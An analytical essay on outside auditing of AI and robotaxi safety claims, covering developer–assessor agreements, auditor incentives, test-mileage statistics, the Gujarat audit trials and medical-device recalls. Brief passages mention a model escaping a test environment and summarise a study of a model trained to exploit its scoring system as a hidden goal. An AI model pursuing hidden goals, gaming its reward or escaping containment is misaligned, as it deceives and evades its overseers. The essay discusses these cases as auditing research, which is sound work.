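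OpenAI has arranged outside tests of its models before launch since GPT-4, which it describes as a supplement to its own evaluations. METR began to review companies' arguments as well as their models. In a 2025 pilot, it reviewed Anthropic's case that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage, and both the case and the review were revised several times as a result. METR (2026) later reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also drew on evidence from an earlier review, for which it had seen five passages withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

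Two agreements in autumn 2026 went further. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
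| Access | Like an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Power to block a release | None announced | None announced |

METR's access at Anthropic looks broader, though Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Employee-like access is especially useful for finding overlooked hazards, because someone who can read ordinary internal discussions may notice a problem that no prepared list of questions covered. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of four organisations with different skills. Apollo Research, for example, specialises in deception by AI models, and its *Scheming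 research* lists strategic deception, scheming and sabotage as the subjects it assessed in GPT-5.6. But if each assessor has its own subject, all four may miss a hazard that falls between those subjects.

OpenAI's right to request publication delays could matter more than its right to redact. A critical report published a month after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it, and many users will already depend on the model. A request is weaker than a veto, though, and a short delay may be justified if a report would reveal a security hole before the company can fix it.

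Anthropic compared its METR assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks. The two have similar access, but a bank examiner works for a public authority that can restrict the bank, while METR's staff can publish a warning but cannot stop Anthropic from releasing the model. Both agreements therefore still amount to self-attestation, because only the developer can refuse a release, though its critics are far better informed.

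### Cost, secrecy and dependence

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and audits at the top levels several million dollars a year. A company just large enough to face SB 53's fuller duties could afford a $1 million audit even several times a year, since each would cost about 0.2% of its revenue. A small developer would find it much harder to pay, which is a good reason to require less of companies whose models are well behind the most advanced.

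The delay from an audit could be a bigger problem than the fee. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and Anthropic went from a restricted release to a public one in less than three months. But the restricted period is a good time to do most of the audit. Auditors could have started on the company's safety procedures and draft safeguards in April, and left only the final model and its classifiers for June.

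Secrecy is a more serious objection, because an auditor who can copy a model's weights or read its training methods is another person who might leak them. Companies already manage this risk with financial auditors and security testers. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. Secrecy also makes it hard for the public to judge an auditor's conclusions. METR partly addresses this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, by stating that the report notes every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to guess whether the missing text would change the result.

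The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. METR took part in that four-company exercise, tested Mythos 5 before release and belongs to both of the autumn agreements. If its methods have a blind spot, the whole industry may share it. The shortage also weakens the EU code, since a company that can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme and a body that audits the auditors, similar to the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Both would take years to build properly, and hurrying could produce many auditors who do only superficial checks.

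Assessors' dependence on developers would remain a problem even with more auditors. An assessor that charges no fee still needs access, and a company that dislikes its reports could offer less next time. Standard contracts would help, as would requiring companies to explain publicly why they dropped an assessor. Paying assessors through an independent fund would remove the financial pressure. None of these measures would require a company to wait for an assessor's report or act on it. Even under the EU code, which requires some outside evaluation, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

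## What theory says about signed claims, paid auditors and test mileage

Regulators and customers in all four industries rely on statements that developers sign about their own products. Most of these statements are probably honest. Economists have worked out when a company would profit from signing a false one, and when a paid auditor would profit from approving it. For statistical reasons, even an honest developer with a good auditor can't learn much about rare failures from a short test.

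### When a false signature pays

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, public enforcement of*, survey the economics of catching and punishing people who break rules. In the simplest case, a company that cares only about money will sign honestly if

g < p × f

where g is its gain from a false claim, p is the chance that someone catches and punishes it, and f is the penalty.

Suppose a robotaxi company has evidence that its cars aren't ready for motorways at night, but could earn an extra $20 million by signing a statement that they are. If it has a 50% chance of being caught, any penalty above $40 million should deter it. If the chance is only 10%, the penalty has to exceed $200 million, and one maximum fine under California's SB 53 ($1 million) deters only a lie worth less than $100,000.

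A false claim is less likely to be detected when the harm is rare. If the cars have serious crashes at twice the human rate, they have about a 37% chance of at least one in their first million motorway miles. Suppose nobody examines the company's test records until there is a serious crash, and investigators then uncover the false claim one time in three. The chance of detection over those million miles is only about 12%, so the penalty has to exceed $160 million. The company may also fix the fault before anyone notices. A delayed penalty is also a weaker deterrent, since a company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats a $200 million penalty five years away as about $124 million today.

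Polinsky and Shavell show that enforcers' mistakes also weaken deterrence. When guilty companies escape or innocent ones are punished, honesty protects a company less. If 30% of the guilty companies that investigators examine escape and 10% of the innocent ones pay the penalty, the deterrent effect of the expected penalty falls by 40%. The robotaxi company's penalty would have to rise from $160 million to about $270 million to compensate.

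Fines have limited power to deter because a company can't pay more than it has, a limit that *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses. For a start-up with $50 million in assets and a 10% chance of being caught, no fine can deter a lie worth more than $5 million. Prison can still deter the person who signs, which is a good reason for California to require robotaxi companies to sign under penalty of perjury. But that person may be an engineer who gets little of the $20 million and fears being fired for refusing.

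It therefore helps to punish a false signature before a crash happens. A regulator could inspect the raw test data behind a quarter of all applications. If its inspectors spotted four in five fabrications in that data, the chance of detection would be 20% before any car reached a motorway, and a $100 million penalty would be enough.

Reputation can add to the penalty. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studies how a valuable brand can keep a seller honest without an outside enforcer. In their model, as summarised in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989), the seller charges more than its costs and keeps quality high to protect those future profits. Waymo's future business may well be worth more to it than any fine it would face. A company that is running out of money has much less to protect,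 and a lie damages a company's reputation only if people discover it.

None of this prevents honest mistakes. A developer has a better reason to look for hazards it has overlooked if it must pay for every crash its cars cause, even when it wasn't careless.

### Why a company might disclose bad results anyway

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that companies will reveal the truth without a disclosure law. For example, a seller has a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples, and may stay silent or be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. Silence suggests that the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best by stating the number, even a monopolist who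 will never see the buyer again.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who chooses which facts to mention. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes anything he leaves out is bad. If robotaxi passengers reasoned like this, a company would publish its results for motorways at night without being told to, since withholding them would look worse than almost any result.

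But the argument holds only if buyers can check the seller's claims. Anyone can count the apples in a box, and a regulator can check whether a company drove 25,000 miles on motorways and how many collisions it had. "Our cars are ready for motorways at night" is harder to check, and closer to Grossman's example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The seller must also know the quality of its own product. A developer may not have tested its cars in roadworks, and if outsiders can't tell untested cars from cars that failed, a developer with bad results can keep quiet and pass for one that hasn't run the tests.

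Milgrom's full-disclosure result also depends on the buyer being able to tell whether the salesman has reported everything. Milgrom found that when a buyer can absorb only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A car that fails one roadworks test in ten will pass about 90 tests out of 100, so its maker can fill a short summary with 50 passes. A sceptic who knows about the other 50 tests will discount the summary, but someone who doesn't may think the car's record is perfect. The FDA's change plans reduce this problem by requiring the developer to specify its test before running it.

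Buyers also have to be sceptical, but few people read a safety report before ordering a taxi. On a half-closed motorway, road workers face some of the greatest danger from a robotaxi, but they aren't customers, so their scepticism can't lower its price. A regulator or an insurer could be sceptical for them by assuming the car can't handle any road condition for which there are no test results.

The last condition is that disclosure is cheap. Grossman warned that his theorem fails otherwise, and asked readers to treat his policy conclusion "with extreme caution". The full evidence for a robotaxi's safety is expensive to prepare, and publishing it could help competitors. Grossman also accepted that disclosure laws seem useful when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the hidden defects of a house. Scope expansions have the same difficulty, because few passengers would have thought to ask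 Waymo about closed motorway ramps.

Grossman's alternative was a warranty. A seller who can't prove that a product is good can promise to pay if it breaks, and buyers will be suspicious of a seller who promises less than full compensation. A warranty would suit an AI agent that makes payments, because its developer could refund any payment the user hadn't authorised. It works less well for fatal crashes, which money can't put right, or for a developer that might go bankrupt.

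### What a paid auditor has to lose

An outside auditor can be tempted too. It will fail an unfit client if

V < q × L

where V is the profit it would lose if the client went elsewhere, q is the chance of being caught passing an unfit system, and L is what being caught would cost it.

Suppose an AI developer buys a $1 million audit four times a year for five years, and a quarter of each fee is profit. The auditor would make $5 million in profit from that client. If a dishonest audit has a 5% chance of being caught, the auditor must stand to lose more than $100 million for honesty to be more profitable. For a client that wants only one audit, the threshold is $5 million. An auditor that works with a client for years learns a lot about its systems, but also has more to lose by failing them.

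*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) gives a fuller model of credit rating agencies, which rate bonds for the companies that issue them. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published. An agency earns nothing by proposing a low rating, so it inflates the rating whenever its fee exceeds what it expects to lose from damage to its reputation. That expected loss is often small because many bad bonds never default, just as many unsafe cars never have a serious crash.

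Rating agencies profit most from inflating ratings when many investors take them at face value, and Bolton and colleagues expect more inflation in booms and for large or repeat clients. Most robotaxi passengers and chatbot users probably resemble the trusting investors. An auditor could also lose business by being strict when developers are racing to release new products.

Competition between auditors can make matters worse. Suppose every auditor is honest but each has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a particular unfit system. If their errors are independent, a developer that tries three auditors and publishes only the best report has a 27% chance of getting a pass. If the developer had to publish all three reports, the extra audits would make the fault harder to hide. In the model, two rating agencies often serve the market less well than one because the issuer can shop around. *Opacity,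 Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* examines the case where outsiders can't see which agencies the issuer approached. The EU's rule that device makers must disclose earlier applications that a notified body refused is a sensible defence against this shopping.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) gives a more optimistic view of competition. In its model, competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, while a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard and still keep much of the value that certification creates. If buyers assume that uncertified products are bad, makers will pay a lot just to be certified, and the certifier gains little by publishing more.

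The two models differ mainly because certifiers in Lizzeri's model commit in advance to a rule about what they will reveal, while the rating agencies in the other can adjust each report to please the client. Competition between auditors is therefore more likely to help if they must publish whatever they find, which makes the publication terms in OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with their assessors very important.

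A pass/fail result can also hide too much. *Coarse Grades* notes that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which tests electrical products, typically keep the exact results confidential. An insurer couldn't tell from a certificate for "motorways" whether a car had passed easily in light traffic but only just in roadworks. Even so, in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found that a certifier gives sellers more reason to improve their products than they would have without one, though quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

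Bolton and colleagues recommend requiring issuers to pay for a rating before they see it and requiring every rating to be published. Paying first removes the agency's reward for a generous rating, and publication stops issuers from shopping for the most favorable one. An agency with a guaranteed fee may do careless work, so Bolton and colleagues also want someone to oversee its methods. Researchers tried similar reforms on factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

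### How much test miles can prove

Suppose a system fails on a fraction F of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − F) is close to −F when F is small. So after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

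If a car drove California's minimum of 25,000 test miles without a crash, the rule of three would show only that it crashes less often than about once every 8,300 miles. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000, so a car that crashed 60 times as often could still complete the test without a crash. If only 1,000 of the test miles were on motorways at night, the upper limit on its crash rate in those conditions would be one every 333 miles.

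Death rates are much harder to measure than injury or crash rates. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The same test would require 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, which a large company can manage.

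Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even more miles. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars' true fatality rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving an improvement.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula above. The blog Driverless Future argues for counting fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and gets 291 million miles. Neither correction greatly reduces the mileage needed.

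Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive such distances before launch, and it still is. Even Waymo drove most of its driverless miles after its public launch.

An auditor or regulator who examines 25,000 clean miles can check that the company really drove them, but can't get more statistical information out of them than the company did. To learn more, the verifier needs trials that concentrate on dangerous situations. If a car meets one closed lane every 1,000 miles, it meets only 25 in 25,000 miles, and a clean record would still allow a failure rate at closures as high as about 11%. Passing 300 staged closures would lower that upper limit to 1%, provided they were as varied and difficult as real ones.

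The rule applies to AI models too, but only if the test cases resemble ordinary use. If an AI agent completes 3,000 typical tasks without an unauthorised action, its rate of such actions is probably below 1 in 1,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean hundreds of unauthorised actions. The test also doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who searches for the one request that works.

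### When earlier evidence counts

Treating a car as if nobody knew anything about it before the test is too pessimistic, because developers have earlier records, simulations and engineering analysis. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock, recommends asking how much the test miles add to the confidence people already had. It also warns that earlier miles count in full only if nothing relevant has changed since.

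Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that a robotaxi crashes on motorways as often as a human driver, and a 10% chance that it crashes ten times as often. If it then drives 25,000 miles without a crash, the chance that it has the higher crash rate falls only to about 7%. After 250,000 miles without a crash, that chance falls to about 0.2%. If the developer had started by putting the chance of the higher rate at 1%, it could claim a chance of 0.7% after the shorter test. The starting estimate therefore matters much more than the 25,000 miles, and a good verifier should spend more time on the reasons for it than on the mileage.

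Those reasons are strongest when the expansion leaves the relevant part of the task unchanged. An engine works much the same over an ocean as over land, so the FAA could use shutdown rates from ordinary flights to judge longer ones. A robotaxi's record in town is good evidence that its brakes and computers are reliable, but poor evidence that it can recognise a closed motorway lane.

### The case for letting developers decide

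The developer usually knows more about its system than anyone else. It has records of failed tests and near misses, engineers who can explain them, and the means to run new tests quickly. Regulators have few such engineers, which is partly why the FAA delegates certification work. Officials who understand the evidence less well than the applicant may refuse good systems and approve bad ones. If a system has too few test miles, a longer review can't supply the missing evidence.

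Lawsuits can punish a developer that wrongly judges its system ready. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares this approach with rules set in advance. Liability looks better when companies know much more about the risks than officials do, but worse when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might never be sued. Robotaxi crashes are fairly easy to trace to a company, but harm from a language model may be spread among thousands of people who never learn its cause. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health ought to be directly constrained.

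Rules set in advance can help developers. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts make mistakes and that the fear of unpredictable lawsuits discourages useful new products. A company that has met a clear safety standard could face smaller penalties or none, but it might then have less reason to look for hazards the standard missed.

The most serious argument for self-attestation is the harm done by delay. Kalra and Paddock warn that wrongly rejecting a safer car would "needlessly perpetuate the risks posed by human drivers". If a robotaxi fleet would replace a billion miles of human driving a year and halve the roughly 11 deaths expected on those miles, delaying it three months for review would result in about 1.4 more deaths.

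The review may also save lives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the cars are three times as dangerous as human drivers, which would mean about 22 extra deaths in the year before anyone discovered the fault. A review that catches half of such faults saves about 1.1 lives on average. The delay leads to about 1.2 deaths on average, because it does harm only in the 90% of cases where the cars are good. On these numbers the developer is narrowly right to object. If the review took one month, the delay would lead to only about 0.4 deaths on average, and the review would clearly be worthwhile.

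Such a calculation relies on the developer's own estimate of safety and assumes that the whole fleet is ready to start at once. Most expansions begin with a few cars, so a short delay at the start directly causes few deaths, though it can also delay the larger service that follows. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in. A regulator could allow a small motorway service after a quick check, then complete its full review while the cars accumulate the mileage that nobody could have supplied beforehand.

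## Experiments on auditors, disclosure and signatures

In theory, a paid auditor will pass an unfit client if the fees at stake outweigh the risk of exposure. Researchers tested this on real auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, by changing who chose and paid them.

### How factories bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

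*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that many pollution audits were too cheap to be genuine. Auditing a typical textile factory properly cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

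Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the ordinary system and randomly chose the other 233 for a reform with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
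4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

With a 20% chance of a repeat check at each factory, an auditor who invented results at ten factories would have about an 89% chance of a repeat check on at least one of them, if the checks were independent.

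Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of the ordinary factories, whose auditors did not expect it. Auditors' readings could then be compared with independent ones under both systems.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat check | 56% | 62% |
| Gap (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |

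The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports. Under the ordinary system, cheating was worst for airborne particles. Auditors reported 93% of those readings as within the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors also put 73% of their particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. A reading just below the limit makes a factory look legal without making it look suspiciously clean. Auditors under the reformed system still reported too many readings in that range, so some cheating or guesswork continued.

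In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution at the reformed factories than at the ordinary ones. This suggests that the improvement didn't come just from more honest auditors volunteering for the reform. The firms evidently knew how to do an honest audit and did so more often when they had a financial incentive.

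### Did the factories get cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. A few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group account for part of the difference. Capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

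The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The effect was probably small because the regulator rarely threatened to close a factory for slightly exceeding a limit, so honest reports gave those factories little reason to pollute less. When pollution was over ten times the limit, the regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases. An honest audit of an AI model would also achieve less if the developer could release the model whatever the auditor found.

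Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also followed the system for only two years. Over a longer period, the engineering colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial doesn't show whether paying auditors from a central fund would be enough on its own. The reformed factories got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat checks all at once, and there were too few factories to test each part separately.

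The accuracy bonus started a year later, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the reformed factories, with no such jump at the ordinary ones. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. Repeat checks may have helped too, since auditors at ordinary factories became more accurate after one of their clients received a surprise check.

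Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Repeat checks would be a weak deterrent if factories could keep choosing auditors known for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. Similarly, AI assessors paid from an independent fund could still invent their results unless someone checked that they had done the work.

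Repeat checks would be fairly easy to adopt for AI systems. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests on a language model, provided the developer kept the exact version tested. For a robotaxi, the team could restage some of the motorway closures. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because only a handful of organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, whereas 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat's first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where a client's business takes a long time to learn, and longer assignments would suit audits of AI developers.

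The biggest difference is that Gujarat's auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants against fixed limits. The trial provides strong evidence that better incentives reduce false reports about known hazards, but no evidence that they help an auditor think of unlisted ones, such as a robotaxi changing lanes into roadworks.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors, fixed or pooled fees, and random checks in January 2015, according to the International Growth Centre's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random and bar them from projects in which they have a financial or family interest, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

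### Would more government inspectors do better?

The same researchers ran another trial in Gujarat at the same time to test the effect of more frequent inspections by the regulator. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes the design. Out of 960 heavily polluting factories, 481 got extra inspections by the regulator's own staff. Each was guaranteed one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator could not choose which factories received the extra visits.

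*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in which the number of factory inspections more than doubled but compliance rose only slightly. The researchers suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong factories, since random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's usual ones. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of the factories less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In a simulation based on the researchers' economic model, an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one, though this estimate is less certain than the trial's direct results.

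These experiments don't show that private auditors do better than public inspectors. The audit reform also barely changed the share of readings within the limit, and it needed a regulator willing to punish the worst polluters. The inspection trial is better evidence that a regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the most likely problems. For example, a robotaxi regulator could closely examine a move to motorways and approve expansion into another district of similar streets with little review. But Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much each factory polluted, and an AI regulator that relies on developers' summaries may know even less about which models are dangerous.

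Random checks are still useful for measuring how common a problem is and for reaching companies that nobody suspects. A regulator could choose a small share of its inspections at random.

### The same file, a different client

Even an auditor who would never fabricate data may interpret ambiguous evidence in the client's favour. This bias is hard to measure in real court cases because lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceiving some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

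The experts scored each offender on two standard scales for the risk of reoffending. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, and the largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would then score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

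Most of these experts probably thought they were being objective. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that they still didn't see themselves as biased after the researchers sent them their scores for comparison. An auditor's declaration of independence is therefore weak evidence, even if the auditor means it.

Bias also affects who takes the work. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about cases in which the defendant could face execution. Eighteen would work for the defence but not for the prosecution, and these were on average more opposed to the death penalty than those who would work for anyone. Nobody would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence. If the same is true of AI assessors, a developer could get a friendlier report without pressuring the assessor, by choosing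 one that already shares its views. Assigning assessors at random would prevent that, but it wouldn't remove the effect of knowing who the client is.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an ambiguous allegation of child abuse. Participants working for the defence did not rate the allegation as significantly less credible than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did, but they put more emphasis on evidence against it. The difference in emphasis was small and only just statistically significant. Half the participants used a structured method for comparing rival explanations, and it made no significant difference to either result.

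Otzipka and Volbert also point out that the effect in the 2013 experiment was stronger on the less standardised of the two scales. This matters for AI because some of the most important judgements have no standard scale. METR had to judge whether a model could "fully and reliably" automate research, and Anthropic had to decide whether a model's escape from a test environment was serious. An auditor checking whether a robotaxi stopped before a barrier has much less room for interpretation.

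An AI auditor doesn't have to win a case for its client, so the pull to favor the client may be weaker than in court. But an auditor may work with the same developer for years, which could strengthen that pull. Agreeing on pass marks before the tests would help reduce bias. Auditors could also have some of the results graded by people who don't know which company made the model or who is paying for the audit.

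### What people infer from silence

Grossman and Milgrom argued that companies will reveal even bad results because buyers assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a two-player laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

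In theory, receivers should treat silence as a 1. In practice, senders usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones, and receivers guessed too high when the sender was silent. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, so they had good reason to hide low numbers. For example, if receivers guess 2.5 after silence, a sender with a 2 does better by saying nothing. Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

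Passengers and chatbot users rarely get such feedback, and unlike the receivers in the game, they may not know whether a result exists. Regulators and insurers see many developers' reports and later learn about failures, so they should be better at inferring what a missing result means. Even so, the experiment supports requiring developers to list every test they ran, since the threat of suspicion alone doesn't seem to make people disclose bad results.

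### Signing before or after

Moving the signature line once seemed a cheap way to make people more honest. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* that people cheated less if they signed a promise of honesty before filling in a form instead of afterwards. Their evidence included two laboratory experiments and data from a car insurer, whose customers could pay less by understating how far they drove. Customers who signed first appeared to report about 10% more miles. Government agencies began to adopt the idea.

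Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included all the original authors, found no such effect in five new experiments with 4,559 people, or in a close repeat of one original experiment with 1,235. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The customers' supposed mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, which real mileages would not do. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September.

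A regulator therefore shouldn't expect more honest safety claims from moving the signature to the top of the form. These experiments only compared signing first with signing last. They did not test whether signing works better than not signing, or whether legal penalties deter lies, so they aren't evidence against California's rule that robotaxi companies must sign under penalty of perjury, which relies on the threat of punishment.

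### Auditors and a model with a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the team that could only use the model through an ordinary interface did not.

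Only one team was in that position, so its failure could have been bad luck. But the result fits the case for giving auditors more than interface access. Unlike in most real audits, the researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell whether an auditor had missed it.

None of the teams had a paying client to please, so the experiment tested access and skill, not independence. Nobody seems to have run a trial that varies who hires or pays an AI auditor. A trial could combine the two designs by giving many auditors the same model with a planted fault and telling a random half of them that the developer would choose the auditor for its next release. If those auditors reported the fault less often, or called it less serious, the difference would measure how much the hope of future work affects their judgement.

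## Recall records of medical devices

Researchers have compared how often makers recall medical devices that reached the US market by different routes or with different evidence. The FDA publishes enough data to make these comparisons for tens of thousands of devices, including more than 900 that use AI. Nobody seems to have run a trial that randomly varies how much evidence a device's maker must supply.

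### What a recall measures

In a recall, a maker removes a device from use or corrects it, for example by updating an insulin pump's software. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

The FDA grades recalls by danger. Class I recalls are the most serious, because the device could well cause severe injury or death. (Device classes run the other way, with class I the least risky.) Class I made up 9% of the recalls, and class II, where any harm would probably be temporary or serious harm is unlikely, made up 88%. One maker recalled a breathing circuit because it had printed the date of manufacture as the expiry date, an error very unlikely to hurt anyone. In a simple count, that recall has the same weight as one for a heart pump whose catheter pierced patients' hearts.

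All 3,934 recalls were voluntary, and in 96% of cases the maker had found the problem itself. The FDA can order a recall but hasn't done so since 1992. Recall rates therefore depend on how hard makers look for faults and how readily they admit them. In 2023, for example, an FDA inspector found that a warming blanket for hypothermia patients had burned people and that its maker had not filed the injury reports required by law. The maker began a recall in December 2024. If the inspector had missed the burns, the blanket might still look safe in the recall data.

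Makers can also take a dangerous device off the market without a formal recall. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) found 32 withdrawn devices that could not be counted as recalled. One was a stomach balloon for weight loss, which its maker withdrew after the FDA warned doctors about reports of pancreatitis and deaths.

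Recall records also leave out every device the FDA refused. If a demanding review keeps a dangerous heart valve off the market, the recall rate doesn't show the benefit.

### More changes, more recalls

Dubin and colleagues followed 373 devices that received premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021, the FDA had approved about 10,800 supplements, which are makers' filings describing changes to these devices. Makers recalled 97 of the devices (26%), including 20 with at least one class I recall. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall (95% confidence interval 15% to 44%) and a 32% higher risk of a class I recall.

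The researchers used the square root of the number of supplements in their model, so each further supplement adds less risk than the one before. The 28% therefore doesn't compound. If it did, a device with ten extra supplements a year would have about 12 times the risk.

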